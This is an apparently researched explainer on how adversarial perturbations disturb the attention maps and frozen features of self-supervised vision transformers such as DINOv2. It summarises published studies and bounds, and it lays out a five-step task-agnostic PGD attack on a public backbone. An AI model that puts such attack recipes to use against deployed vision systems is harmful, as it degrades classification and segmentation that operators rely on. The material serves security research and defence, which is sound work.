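# Adversarial robustness of attention maps and frozen features in self-supervised vision transformers

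## What are attention maps, frozen features and adversarial perturbations?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector and mixes the vectors through an operation called attention. Self-supervised vision transformers learn to do this from images alone, without human labels. One example is DINO, which Facebook AI Research released in 2021; DINOv2 and DINOv3 are its successors. Most people who use these networks don't train them. Many download one, leave its parameters unchanged and fit a small model to its outputs, which are therefore called frozen features. The network's attention weights can also be laid over the image to form an attention map, which in DINO often traces an object that nobody has labelled.

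An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too faint to notice, computed to make a model fail. It can disrupt both the features and the attention maps, so a segmentation or detection system built on an unmodified network is also at risk.

### One image through the network

ViT-S/16 is a small vision transformer; the S stands for "small" and the 16 for the side of a patch in pixels. The design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which adapted the transformer from language processing with as few changes as possible. The network divides a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix maps to a vector of 384 numbers, the patch token. The network adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the grid, to each patch token because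 attention alone does not account for the order of the patches. An extra learned vector, [CLS], goes before the 196 patch tokens and gathers a summary of the whole image. The name is short for "class" and is still used in self-supervised networks, although they have no classes to learn.

So 197 tokens enter the first of twelve layers. Each layer performs attention and then passes every token separately through a small two-stage network (an MLP). Both times it adds the result to the tokens it started from:

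z′ = Attention(Norm(z)) + z

z″ = MLP(Norm(z′)) + z′

Here z stands for the 197 tokens, and Norm rescales each token to a standard spread. Attention is the only step in which tokens exchange information, and it has no built-in measure of distance, so a patch in one corner can influence a patch in the opposite corner from the first layer on.

ViT-S runs attention six times in parallel, in six attention heads. An attention head multiplies every token by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for that pair, and the scores become weights:

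A = softmax(q kᵀ / √d), with d = 64

Softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales each row to sum to one. Because of the exponential, a modest change in a score can shift a lot of weight. The attention head then outputs A v, which contains, for each token, a weighted average of all the tokens' values. The layer joins the outputs of its six heads and multiplies them by one more matrix. After the twelfth layer and a final normalisation, the model outputs 197 tokens, one [CLS] token and 196 patch tokens, each with 384 numbers.

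Pictures of attention usually show only one row of the 197 × 197 matrix A, the row for the [CLS] query in the last layer. To make the picture, researchers drop [CLS]'s attention weight on itself, arrange the other 196 weights in a 14 × 14 grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph. Each attention head produces its own map. The well-known DINO pictures look much finer than 14 × 14 because they use 480-pixel images and 8-pixel patches, which make a 60 × 60 grid. The other rows also produce maps, one for every patch, so the term "the attention map" is ambiguous unless the layer, attention head and query are specified.

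The attention map contains the weights from the formula but not the values v, so an output can change while its map stays the same. In the last layer, the map's [CLS] row affects only the [CLS] output, and the 196 patch tokens come from the other 196 rows.

### Learning without labels

DINO's training method is self-distillation, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, describe as a network learning from an averaged copy of itself. The copy is the "teacher", the network in training the "student". From each image the method takes two large crops of 224 pixels, typically more than half of the scene, and several small crops of 96 pixels, and distorts them with colour changes, blur and solarisation. The teacher processes only the large crops and the student all of them. A small add-on network, which users later discard, turns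 each [CLS] output into a probability distribution over thousands of unnamed dimensions. The student's parameters then move so that its distribution for one crop matches the teacher's distribution for a different crop of the same image. The teacher follows at a distance as a running average:

θ(teacher) ← λ θ(teacher) + (1 − λ) θ(student), with λ rising from 0.996 to 1

Both networks could learn to give the same output for every image. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running mean from the teacher's scores, which stops any one dimension from dominating, and by sharpening the teacher's distribution, which stops it from becoming uniform. Averaging the student's weights over time to form the teacher was also essential. When Caron and colleagues used a plain copy of the student as the teacher, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on ImageNet fell from 72.8 to 0.1 per cent.

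Masked-image training hides part of the image and trains the network to fill the gap. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried a simple early form, in which they corrupted half of the patch tokens and trained the network to predict the average colour of each corrupted patch. Later methods differ mainly in what the network must predict, as *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) summarises. MAE reconstructs the hidden patches from the few that remain visible. MSN gives a student network a partly masked view and trains it to match a teacher's summary of another view, without reconstructing pixels. iBOT combines DINO's self-distillation with a masked objective, and DINOv2 uses both on a larger, curated set of images. DINO's loss applies only to the [CLS] output, so its patch tokens are trained only through their contribution to [CLS], whereas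 iBOT and DINOv2 also train the patch tokens directly.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presents the next model in the line, which keeps this double loss and enlarges the network to 6.7 billion parameters. In this larger run, classification, which relies on [CLS], kept improving, but segmentation, which relies on the patch tokens, declined after roughly 200,000 training steps, while more and more unrelated patches came to resemble each other. Gram anchoring counters this by penalising changes in the pairwise similarities between patch tokens relative to an earlier stage of training, though the tokens themselves can still change. DINOv2 has a different fault, high-norm tokens, which *PoseBench* (2026) describes as artifacts that degrade the patch features. A later variant of DINOv2 suppresses them with registers, extra learned tokens next to [CLS], and DINOv3 has four of these.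 *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer backbone trained to imitate DINOv3 and two other models.

### Why DINO's maps drew notice

Caron and colleagues did more than print attractive pictures. They turned the [CLS] maps into masks by keeping the patches that hold most of the weight, and compared the masks with human-drawn objects in the validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Their score is the Jaccard similarity, the overlap of the two masks divided by the area that they cover together. For ViT-S/16 they report:

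| How the network got its weights | Jaccard similarity (%) |
|---|---|
| Random, no training | 22.0 |
| Supervised, with ImageNet labels | 27.3 |
| DINO | 45.9 |
| MoCo-v2 | 46.3 |
| SwAV | 46.8 |
| BYOL | 47.8 |

With 8-pixel patches the first three scores are 21.8, 23.7 and 44.7, so training with labels adds very little to an untrained network's score, while training without labels roughly doubles it. Three other label-free methods, MoCo-v2, SwAV and BYOL, all score slightly higher than DINO on this measure. A score of 45.9 is still not good segmentation by any practical standard. The network never learned to produce masks, and Caron and colleagues show the best attention head of each model in the accompanying pictures, so a typical head is probably less tidy. The main text gives the threshold as 60 per cent of the attention weight and the appendix gives it as 80 per cent, yet the scores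 are identical for the three networks that appear in both places.

### One frozen backbone, many heads

In most applications the transformer is only the backbone, the part that turns an image into tokens. A small model called a head then uses those tokens for one task. The head can be as simple as a single matrix. For ViT-S and the 21 classes of PASCAL VOC (20 kinds of object and the background), a linear segmentation head has about 8,000 parameters, compared with 21 million in the backbone. Several heads can share one pass through the backbone, which saves computation. *Dithering Defense* (2026), for example, uses one small DINOv2 for classification, segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval.

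A classifier makes one prediction per image and usually takes [CLS] as its input. Segmentation and depth estimation are "dense" tasks, which require a prediction for every location, so their heads take the patch tokens. For example, Siméoni and colleagues track DINOv3 during training with a linear classifier on [CLS] and a linear segmentation layer on the patch tokens.

This division is only a convention, and many systems don't follow it. Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, attach their classifier to the [CLS] tokens of the last four layers, 1,536 numbers in all. In some of their experiments, Pulfer and colleagues join [CLS] to every patch token before segmentation. *RootQuantV2* (2026), which estimates the length of plant roots from underground photographs, runs a frozen DINOv3 on images of 896 × 896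 pixels and pools [CLS] with all 3,136 patch tokens. These choices affect which tokens an attacker has to disturb.

The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the human annotation assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If each labels 100 pixels "dog" and they agree on 80, the ratio is 80/120, or 67 per cent. For a single mask, this is the Jaccard similarity again. The mIoU is the mean over all classes. With only a linear layer on frozen patch tokens, the largest DINOv3 reaches 86.6 per cent on PASCAL VOC and 55.9 per cent on ADE20k, a harder collection of scenes. Siméoni and colleagues report 83.1 and 49.5 for DINOv2. Frozen features are good enough that many builders have no strong reason to retrain a public backbone, so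 an attacker can download the same backbone they use.

### What the attacker does

The attacker starts from an image x and looks for a nearby image x + δ on which the model makes an error. The perturbation budget defines how close the two images must be. It is usually a limit on the change in any single colour value. With a limit of 8/255, no value may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

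In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network and its parameters, and can therefore compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and observe the results. A transfer attack works around this limit by computing the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose parameters the attacker has, and applying it to the target in the hope that both fail in the same way. The loss may come from the head of one task, or it may depend only on the backbone's features and measure how far they move from their original values, which makes the attack task-agnostic.

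Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack. Starting from the original image, it repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the nearest allowed value. The common version steps along the sign of the gradient, so every pixel changes by the same amount. Pulfer and colleagues take 50 steps with a budget of 8/255, then round the result to whole grey levels, save it as an ordinary image file and reload it before testing. Saving and reloading is easy to skip but worth doing, because a perturbation that exists only in floating-point numbers does not threaten a system that receives files.

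To say how far the features have moved, researchers mostly use cosine similarity:

cos(z, z′) = z · z′ / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the clean and attacked vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores length, so a token whose vector doubles in length counts as unchanged. It also depends on where the origin lies. In some backbones, all features share a large common component that makes any two images score as similar, so Pulfer and colleagues subtract the average feature vector before comparing.

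### How small is small?

Many papers state a second budget, the peak signal-to-noise ratio or PSNR, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared change over all colour values, in grey levels. Pulfer and colleagues aim for 40 dB. Solving for MSE gives 6.5, and its square root, about 2.55 grey levels out of 255, is the typical change to a value. (Their printed formula combines a peak of 255 with images scaled from 0 to 1, which cannot be meant literally; both have to be on the same scale.)

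A limit of 8/255 allows much more distortion than a PSNR limit of 40 dB. If every value changed by the full 8 levels, the MSE would be 64 and the PSNR about 30 dB, with roughly ten times the squared error of a 40 dB image. An attack can meet both limits by changing some values more than others. For example, changing one value in ten by 8 levels and leaving the rest alone gives a PSNR of almost exactly 40 dB. Two papers that both report "8/255" may therefore have tested perturbations of quite different strength, which readers can't tell unless the papers also give the PSNR.

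The 8/255 limit is common in work on these backbones. For example, *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses it with 20 steps of PGD against DINOv2. Perturbations of this size may be visible. Rando and colleagues chose their limits by eye and noted small artifacts at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 7.65 grey levels. They saw none at their lowest limit, 0.001, but that is only about a quarter of one grey level, so rounding to an ordinary image file would remove the perturbation.

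### Blur is not an attacker

The word "robust" covers two properties in this literature. Siméoni and colleagues use it for features that hold up when images differ from the training data. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) finds that a detector built on DINOv3 withstands compression, downscaling, noise and blur, and suggests this may be because DINOv3's training already involved scaled and blurred views. These distortions are not tailored to the network. The second property is resistance to changes that an attacker does tailor to it. A 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 values, and the attacker can use the gradient to find which combination of tiny changes to them does the most damage to the network's output.

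Pulfer and colleagues use "robustness" only for ordinary distortions and "security" when there is an adversary. They measured both on one frozen DINOv2 ViT-S, with heads for classification and segmentation on PASCAL VOC. On clean images, classification accuracy was 96.3 per cent and segmentation mIoU was 81.4 per cent. These scores fell only to 94.5 and 80.3 after a wide blur, and to 95.8 and 81.2 after JPEG compression at quality 50. Turning the images upside down did more damage, lowering segmentation to 61.0. White-box attacks on each task, at 40 dB, lowered classification to 0.0 and segmentation to 11.8.

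## How does a small change in pixels become a change in attention and in features?

A vision transformer's first operation is linear, so a perturbation δ to a patch changes its token by exactly Eδ, where E is the learned matrix that turns the patch's colour values into the token. How far the token moves depends on the pattern of δ as well as its size. Each of the token's 384 numbers is a weighted sum of the 768 colour values. If the attacker changes every value by the same small amount, with signs that match the weights for one of these numbers, all 768 contributions to that number add up. With random signs, most of them cancel, and the sum is typically about √768, or 28, times smaller. This is one reason random noise does much less damage than an attack of the same strength.

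The [CLS] token contains no pixels, so the perturbation doesn't change its initial value. In the first layer its query stays the same, and the perturbation can reach it only through the keys and values of the patches. In later layers its query changes as well.

The score of patch j in the row of token i is s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d, so changes in the query and the key produce

Δs_ij = (Δq_i · k_j + q_i · Δk_j + Δq_i · Δk_j) / √d

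Changing a patch's query affects one row of the attention matrix, while changing its key affects the patch's score in all 197 rows. The scores are more sensitive when queries and keys are long. If q_i is twice as long, the same small change in k_j changes the score by twice as much.

### From scores to weights

For very small changes in the scores, the derivative of softmax gives the change in the weights:

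dA_ij = A_ij (ds_ij − Σ_k A_ik ds_ik)

The sum is the average score change in the row, weighted by the current attention weights. A patch gains weight only if its score rises by more than this average, so adding the same amount to every score has no effect. The factor A_ij in front makes a patch with almost no weight respond slowly at first.

A small change in a patch's score shifts attention weights most when two patches split the weight evenly. If one of their scores rises by 0.1, that patch's weight grows by about 0.025. If one patch holds 99 per cent of the weight, the same rise in the other's score increases the other's weight by only 0.001. If 196 patches share the weight equally, the same rise in one patch's score increases its weight by about 0.0005.

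For a row of attention weights p, the greatest factor by which a small change in the scores can be stretched is the largest singular value of diag(p) − ppᵀ, the matrix of derivatives of the weights with respect to the scores. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) prove that this factor lies between p₂ and p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights. The factor peaks at 1/2, when two patches have half the weight each. It falls to zero as one patch's weight approaches 1, and to 1/N when N patches share the weight equally. On attention maps from ViT-L, a larger vision transformer, the upper bound differed from the true value by only 3.5 per cent on average.

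An attention map that barely responds to small changes in score can still shift substantially under larger ones. When one of two patches has 99 per cent of the weight, its score is 4.6 higher than the other's. As an attack closes that gap, the weights approach an even split, where they are most sensitive to further changes.

Softmax also limits how much the weights can change for a score change of any size. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, a 2026 paper on language models, proves that the absolute changes in a row's weights add up to no more than the largest change in any score. If no score changes by more than 0.1, at most 5 per cent of the weight can move from some patches to others. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the change in the weights is at most half the change in the scores when both are measured in the same norm. Softmax therefore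 doesn't amplify a perturbation, so any amplification inside attention has to come from the dot products that produce the scores or from the values that the weights multiply.

### Four patches

Take a row with only four patches. An attack lowers the score of patch 1 by 0.5 and raises that of patch 3 by 1.5:

| Patch | Clean score | Clean weight | Attacked score | Attacked weight | Weight predicted by the derivative |
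|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.61 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

About 27 per cent of the weight has moved, nearly all of it from patch 1 to patch 3. In an attention map, patch 3 would go from almost dark to as bright as the brightest patch. The derivative gets the direction of the main shift right but underestimates its size, because patch 3 becomes more responsive as it gains weight. PGD avoids much of this error by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

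The effect on the output depends on the values. For simplicity, each value here is a single number. With values (1, 1, 1, −1), the output barely changes, from 0.83 to 0.84. With values (1, 0, −1, 0), the same attention shift lowers the output from 0.53 to 0. The shift moves weight between two patches whose values are equal in the first case and opposite in the second. A shift from one patch of plain sky to another may therefore be harmless even if it looks large on the map.

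How much a token contributes to the attention output also depends on the length of its value vector. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. The paper also found tokens with little attention and very long value vectors in trained models. To account for vector length, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

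### Moved attention and changed values

In an actual attack the values change along with the weights. Write A and V for the clean attention matrix and values, and A′ and V′ for the attacked ones. The change in the output is

A′V′ − AV = ΔA·V + A′·ΔV, with ΔA = A′ − A and ΔV = V′ − V

The change in an attention head's output is exactly ΔA·V + A′·ΔV, for changes of any size. The first term is the effect of moving attention between the original values, and the second is the effect of changing the values under the new attention. Because of the second term, the output can change even if the attention map does not.

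The change can also be split as ΔA·V′ + A·ΔV, which may attribute a different share of it to attention. Suppose the attack in the four-patch example also changes the values from (1, 0, −1, 0) to (0.5, 0, −1, 0). The output then falls by 0.70. Moved attention accounts for 0.53 of this (75 per cent) under the first formula and 0.40 (57 per cent) under the second. Anyone who attributes a share of the damage to attention therefore needs to specify which formula they used.

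For very small changes the ambiguity disappears, because the product of ΔA and ΔV is negligible. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) gives the full expression for this case. A perturbation affects a token's output through the token's own query and through the keys and values of all tokens. In the query and key terms, each token enters as its difference from the attention-weighted average of all tokens, so if the tokens that hold the weight are all alike, moving attention among them does not change the output.

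Researchers can manipulate attention and values separately, as an experiment on a different problem illustrates. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) rescales a vision transformer's internal vectors to make it rely less on misleading cues in the image. Rescaling the values in all blocks worked best, whereas interventions that included queries, keys and the MLP lowered accuracy. These were deliberate corrections inside the network, so they don't show which route an attacker's perturbation takes.

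### The map on display

*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) shows the usual attention map, the [CLS] row of the last block, for each head. This row is a questionable guide to the patch features because it is used only to compute the [CLS] output.

Replacing this row with random weights would change the [CLS] output, and a classifier that uses that output might fail. The 196 patch outputs would remain identical, because each depends on its own row of A and no later step mixes the tokens. A segmentation head that uses only these patch tokens would therefore produce the same mask.

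In a real attack, the map and the patch features will often change together. All rows use the same keys, so a perturbation that changes a patch's key also changes its score in the other patches' rows. But if only the [CLS] query changes in the last block, the map changes without affecting the patch outputs. The patch outputs can also change while the map stays the same, if the perturbation alters the patches' values but not the scores. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), which uses a visible patch to attack attention scores, reports images that were misclassified even though their last-layer maps had only minor changes.

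The separation no longer holds in block 11. Its [CLS] row shapes the [CLS] token that enters block 12, where every patch can give some of its attention to [CLS]. If a patch gives it a weight of 0.05, a change in the [CLS] value enters that patch's attention output at one twentieth of its size. This effect may be small, but each block has several attention heads, and a changed [CLS] row in block 3 has nine more blocks in which to affect the patches.

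The effect on the mask also depends on the segmentation head. When Pulfer and colleagues joined [CLS] to every patch token before segmentation, a change in the last [CLS] row could alter the mask.

### Through twelve layers

Because of the residual connections, the change after a layer is the change before it plus the changes in the attention and MLP outputs. In ViT-S, the change before the final normalisation is therefore the initial change Eδ plus 24 contributions, two per layer.

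The contributions can reinforce or cancel each other, so the total change depends on their directions. Suppose each contribution is 20 per cent as long as the change accumulated so far. If all 24 point the same way, the change grows by a factor of 1.2²⁴, or about 79. If each is at right angles to the accumulated change, the factor is only about 1.6.

Measurements on language models suggest that the layers are not well aligned. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) finds that the directions one layer stretches most are not the ones the next layer stretches most. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) finds at most weak coordination between layers in Llama 3.1 8B, and that the residual path, which passes tokens on unchanged, accounts for a larger share of each layer's response in deeper layers. These results may not hold for vision transformers. An attacker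 can also use the gradient through the whole network to find the perturbation that best exploits whatever alignment exists, so the attack doesn't require the layers to be aligned in general.

Normalisation bounds the inputs to attention but can amplify a small perturbation. It subtracts a token's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) explains that the result always lies on a fixed ellipsoid, so the inputs to attention stay bounded even if the tokens in the residual path grow very large. But dividing by the standard deviation rescales the perturbation too, so the same absolute change has less effect on a high-norm token than on one with small values. *LipsFormer* (2023) points out that the derivative of this operation goes to infinity as the standard deviation approaches zero. Standard implementations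 add a tiny constant to the denominator, which keeps the derivative finite, though it can still be large.

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) followed an attack through all twelve layers of a supervised ViT-B. They took five images from each of 100 ImageNet classes, perturbed each one until its final [CLS] token resembled that of another, randomly chosen image, and compared the clean and attacked tokens layer by layer. In layers 0 to 2, between 80 and 100 per cent of the attacked patch vectors still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their clean counterparts. The difference grew gradually in layers 3 to 8 and sharply in layers 9 to 11.

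The attack targeted the final [CLS] token, which explains some of the late jump. An attack on a middle layer might produce a different curve. The growth across layers is still informative because the attack changed only the pixels. In the middle layers, the MLP outputs diverged first, although the MLP does not use attention. Later, the attention outputs also diverged strongly, while the sums in the residual path stayed more similar. Those sums include the contributions of all earlier layers, many of which hardly changed, so their high cosine similarity can hide a large change in the newest contribution.

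The change can also grow unevenly across layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compared changes caused by adversarial attacks with those caused by harmless transformations in 12 combinations of datasets and models. A single jump between layers often accounted for most of the amplification beyond the level seen with harmless transformations.

### How smooth is attention?

Mathematicians describe how sensitive a function is by its Lipschitz constant, the smallest K for which

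‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y

If a backbone had a small Lipschitz constant, no existing or future attack within a tight budget could move its features far.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that if tokens can be arbitrarily large, standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, meaning no fixed limit on how much its output can change relative to a change in its input. The proof sets one token to zero, which makes all its scores zero, so its attention is uniform and its output is the average of the values. When that token moves slightly, its output changes at a rate that grows with the variance of the other tokens, which has no upper limit.

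In a one-dimensional example, one token is at 0, many others are split evenly between +r and −r, and queries, keys and values equal the tokens themselves. With r = 10, moving the zero token by 0.01 changes its output by about 1. With r = 100, the same movement changes the output by about 76. The movement shifts attention toward one half of the other tokens, and this changes the output more when the halves are further apart.

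A trained vision transformer doesn't satisfy the theorem's premise, because normalisation bounds the inputs to attention. In ViT-S, a normalised token has a length of √384, about 19.6, before the learned scale and shift. Kim and colleagues note that bounded inputs make the constant finite, but dependent on the bound. Castin and colleagues prove an explicit version. For n tokens, none longer than R, the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

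√3 ‖W_V‖ √(‖M‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

W_V is the matrix that produces the values, M combines the query and key matrices with the factor 1/√d, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For fixed R, the limit grows like √n. The case where all tokens give their full attention to the same token shows where the √n comes from. If that token's value changes by a distance ε, all n outputs change by ε, and the combined change has length √n · ε.

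With 197 tokens of length 19.6, and with ‖W_V‖ = 1 and ‖M‖ = 0.1 chosen for illustration, the limit on how much a single attention head can amplify a change is almost 1,900. This would allow a tiny change to become very large, but it doesn't imply that any image produces such a change.

Castin and colleagues also measured the local version of the constant, which describes sensitivity around one input, in the language models BERT and GPT-2. On real text of up to 100 tokens, it grew roughly like n^(1/4), except in pretrained GPT-2, where it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer texts came with larger tokens. Growth reached √n when they inserted artificial tokens, designed to be sensitive, directly before the attention layer. This test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that any real input produces such tokens.

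The bounds can't settle how image size affects vision transformers. Going from 224 to 896 pixels with 16-pixel patches raises the number of tokens from 197 to 3,137. The worst case then grows about fourfold, and the rate observed on text would give a factor of two, but neither figure was measured on a vision transformer.

Multiplying the bounds of all layers gives a bound for the whole network, but it is usually too large to be useful. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of 145 million parameters under such bounds. When it matched the accuracy of an ordinary model, its guaranteed bound was 10²⁶⁴, yet its largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Holding the bound below 10 cut accuracy from 39.4 to 21.2 per cent. A huge bound is not evidence that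 a network is fragile, although a small one would guarantee that small changes to the input have small effects.

Bounds that take the actual attention weights into account are more useful. Yudin and colleagues derive one with a term for the change in values and a term for the change in attention weights, which includes how strongly the softmax responds to changes in its input. In ViT-L, it was tighter than earlier bounds for every layer and attention head they tested. They also trained a ViT-B on the small images of CIFAR-100 with a penalty on the softmax response, which made the model slightly more robust but left it largely vulnerable. Accuracy under a four-step PGD attack with a limit of 2/255 rose from 27.5 to 32.6 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, accuracy rose only from 2.1 to 3.6 per cent.

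Measuring the whole network directly avoids multiplying worst cases. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) estimates how strongly the output of several backbones responds to small changes in different input directions. In DINOv2 and MAE, a few directions account for much of the sensitivity, while Barlow Twins, another label-free method, responds much more evenly. Random noise mostly misses those few directions in DINOv2, but a white-box attack can find them.

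## How far can an attacker move frozen features without knowing the task?

A company can keep its task head private even if its backbone is public. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) both assume an attacker who has the whole encoder but no access to the models built on it. Such an attacker can still use a task-agnostic attack, which Pulfer and colleagues tried on 18 self-supervised backbones.

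### The attack step by step

The attacker first chooses which output tokens to disturb: [CLS], the patch tokens or both. The attack then runs as follows, with f for the backbone and z for the chosen features:

1. Run the backbone on a set of training images and average the results: μ = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ).
2. Run it on the clean image x₀ and subtract the average: z̃₀ = f(x₀) − μ. This vector stays fixed.
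3. Run it on the current attacked image x, subtract μ again, and compute the loss L = cos(f(x) − μ, z̃₀).
4. Take one PGD step that lowers L.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 50 updates, then round the image and save it as a PNG file.

The step size is 0.0004. If each step changed a pixel value by at most that much on a scale from 0 to 1, 50 steps would change it by at most 0.02, or about 5 grey levels. The limit of 8/255 would then never take effect, and only the 40 dB target would limit the attack. *Dithering Defense*, from the same research group, uses a limit of 3/255 and also ends up at roughly 40 dB.

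The printed algorithm starts at the clean image, where the cosine similarity is at its maximum of 1. The gradient there is zero, so apart from rounding errors the image would never change. A reimplementation can avoid this by adding a little random noise at the start. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar method, called a backbone attack, which includes such a random start and omits the centring in steps 1 to 3.

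### What centring adds

Suppose every feature vector from a backbone contains the same component of length 10, plus a component of length 1 that depends on the image. An attack that reverses the image-specific component turns (10, 1) into (10, −1). The cosine similarity between these vectors is 0.98, which looks like almost no change. If the shared component (10, 0) is first subtracted from both, the cosine similarity is −1.

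Pulfer and colleagues found average feature vectors far from the origin in the real backbones DINO ViT-B, CAE ViT-B (another masked-image method) and MSN ViT-L, but centring barely strengthened the attack. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, DINO ViT-B classified 85.0 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 5.6 per cent after an attack without centring and 5.4 per cent with centring. Centring lowered accuracy under attack from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent for DINOv2 and from 10.4 to 9.9 per cent for MSN. The largest drop was for MAE, from 9.2 to 6.2 per cent.

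Geometry probably explains why the gain is so small. The gradient of a cosine with respect to a vector is always perpendicular to that vector. When the common component dominates, the gradient is therefore nearly perpendicular to that component and acts mostly on the image-specific part, even without centring. Centring matters more for interpreting the result, because the uncentred similarity can be 0.98 even when the image-specific part has completely reversed.

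### Which layer to attack

The attacker can also apply the loss to the tokens of an earlier layer. Pulfer and colleagues did this for all twelve layers of DINOv2 ViT-S, once with [CLS] and once with the patch tokens, always at 40 dB. They measured classification accuracy and segmentation mIoU on PASCAL VOC, both in per cent, and the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked [CLS] tokens in the last layer:

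| Attacked layer | [CLS] attack: accuracy | mIoU | Final [CLS] cosine | Patch attack: accuracy | mIoU | Final [CLS] cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 | 1 | 96.3 | 81.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 64.5 | 51.5 | 0.5 | 49.9 | 38.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 41.0 | 0.4 | 56.6 | 45.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 30.5 | 0.1 | 18.7 | 21.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 32.2 | 34.0 | 0.2 | 43.4 | 42.9 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 89.8 | 64.3 | 0.7 | 72.6 | 50.1 | 0.5 |
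| 6 | 91.1 | 63.9 | 0.6 | 60.7 | 42.6 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 82.4 | 61.2 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 32.5 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 64.1 | 44.0 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 38.5 | 27.6 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 22.4 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| 11 | 6.2 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 19.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 11.5 | −0.3 |

Attacks on the last layers do the most damage, which is unsurprising because the heads use the last layer's tokens. Oddly, an attack on layer 3 is also very damaging, while attacks on layers 5 and 6 do much less damage, especially through [CLS], where accuracy stays around 90 per cent. The way changes grow from layer to layer can't fully explain this, since a change made in layer 5 still has seven layers in which to grow. Pulfer and colleagues leave the cause open.

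At least two explanations are possible. The attack may not move the tokens of layers 5 and 6 very far, or it may move them in directions that have little effect on later layers. The similarity at the attacked layer would help distinguish these, but the table gives only the similarity at the end of the network.

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) did measure cosine similarity at the attacked layer, averaged over all tokens, but on other models. The easiest layers to disturb depended on the training method: layers 1 to 3 in MAE, 7 to 9 in DINO, and 11 and 12 in a supervised ViT. The dip at layers 5 and 6 may therefore be specific to DINOv2.

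The last row of the table shows that cosine similarity can be a misleading measure of damage. The attack on [CLS] lowers the final [CLS] token's similarity to its original value to −0.8 and leaves a segmentation mIoU of 19.1. The attack on the patch tokens lowers the [CLS] similarity only to −0.3, but leaves an mIoU of 11.5. For a dense task, the similarity of the patch tokens is more relevant. Even for classification, moving [CLS] further doesn't always do more damage. The [CLS] attack on layer 11 lowers the similarity only to about 0, but leaves slightly lower accuracy than the one on layer 12.

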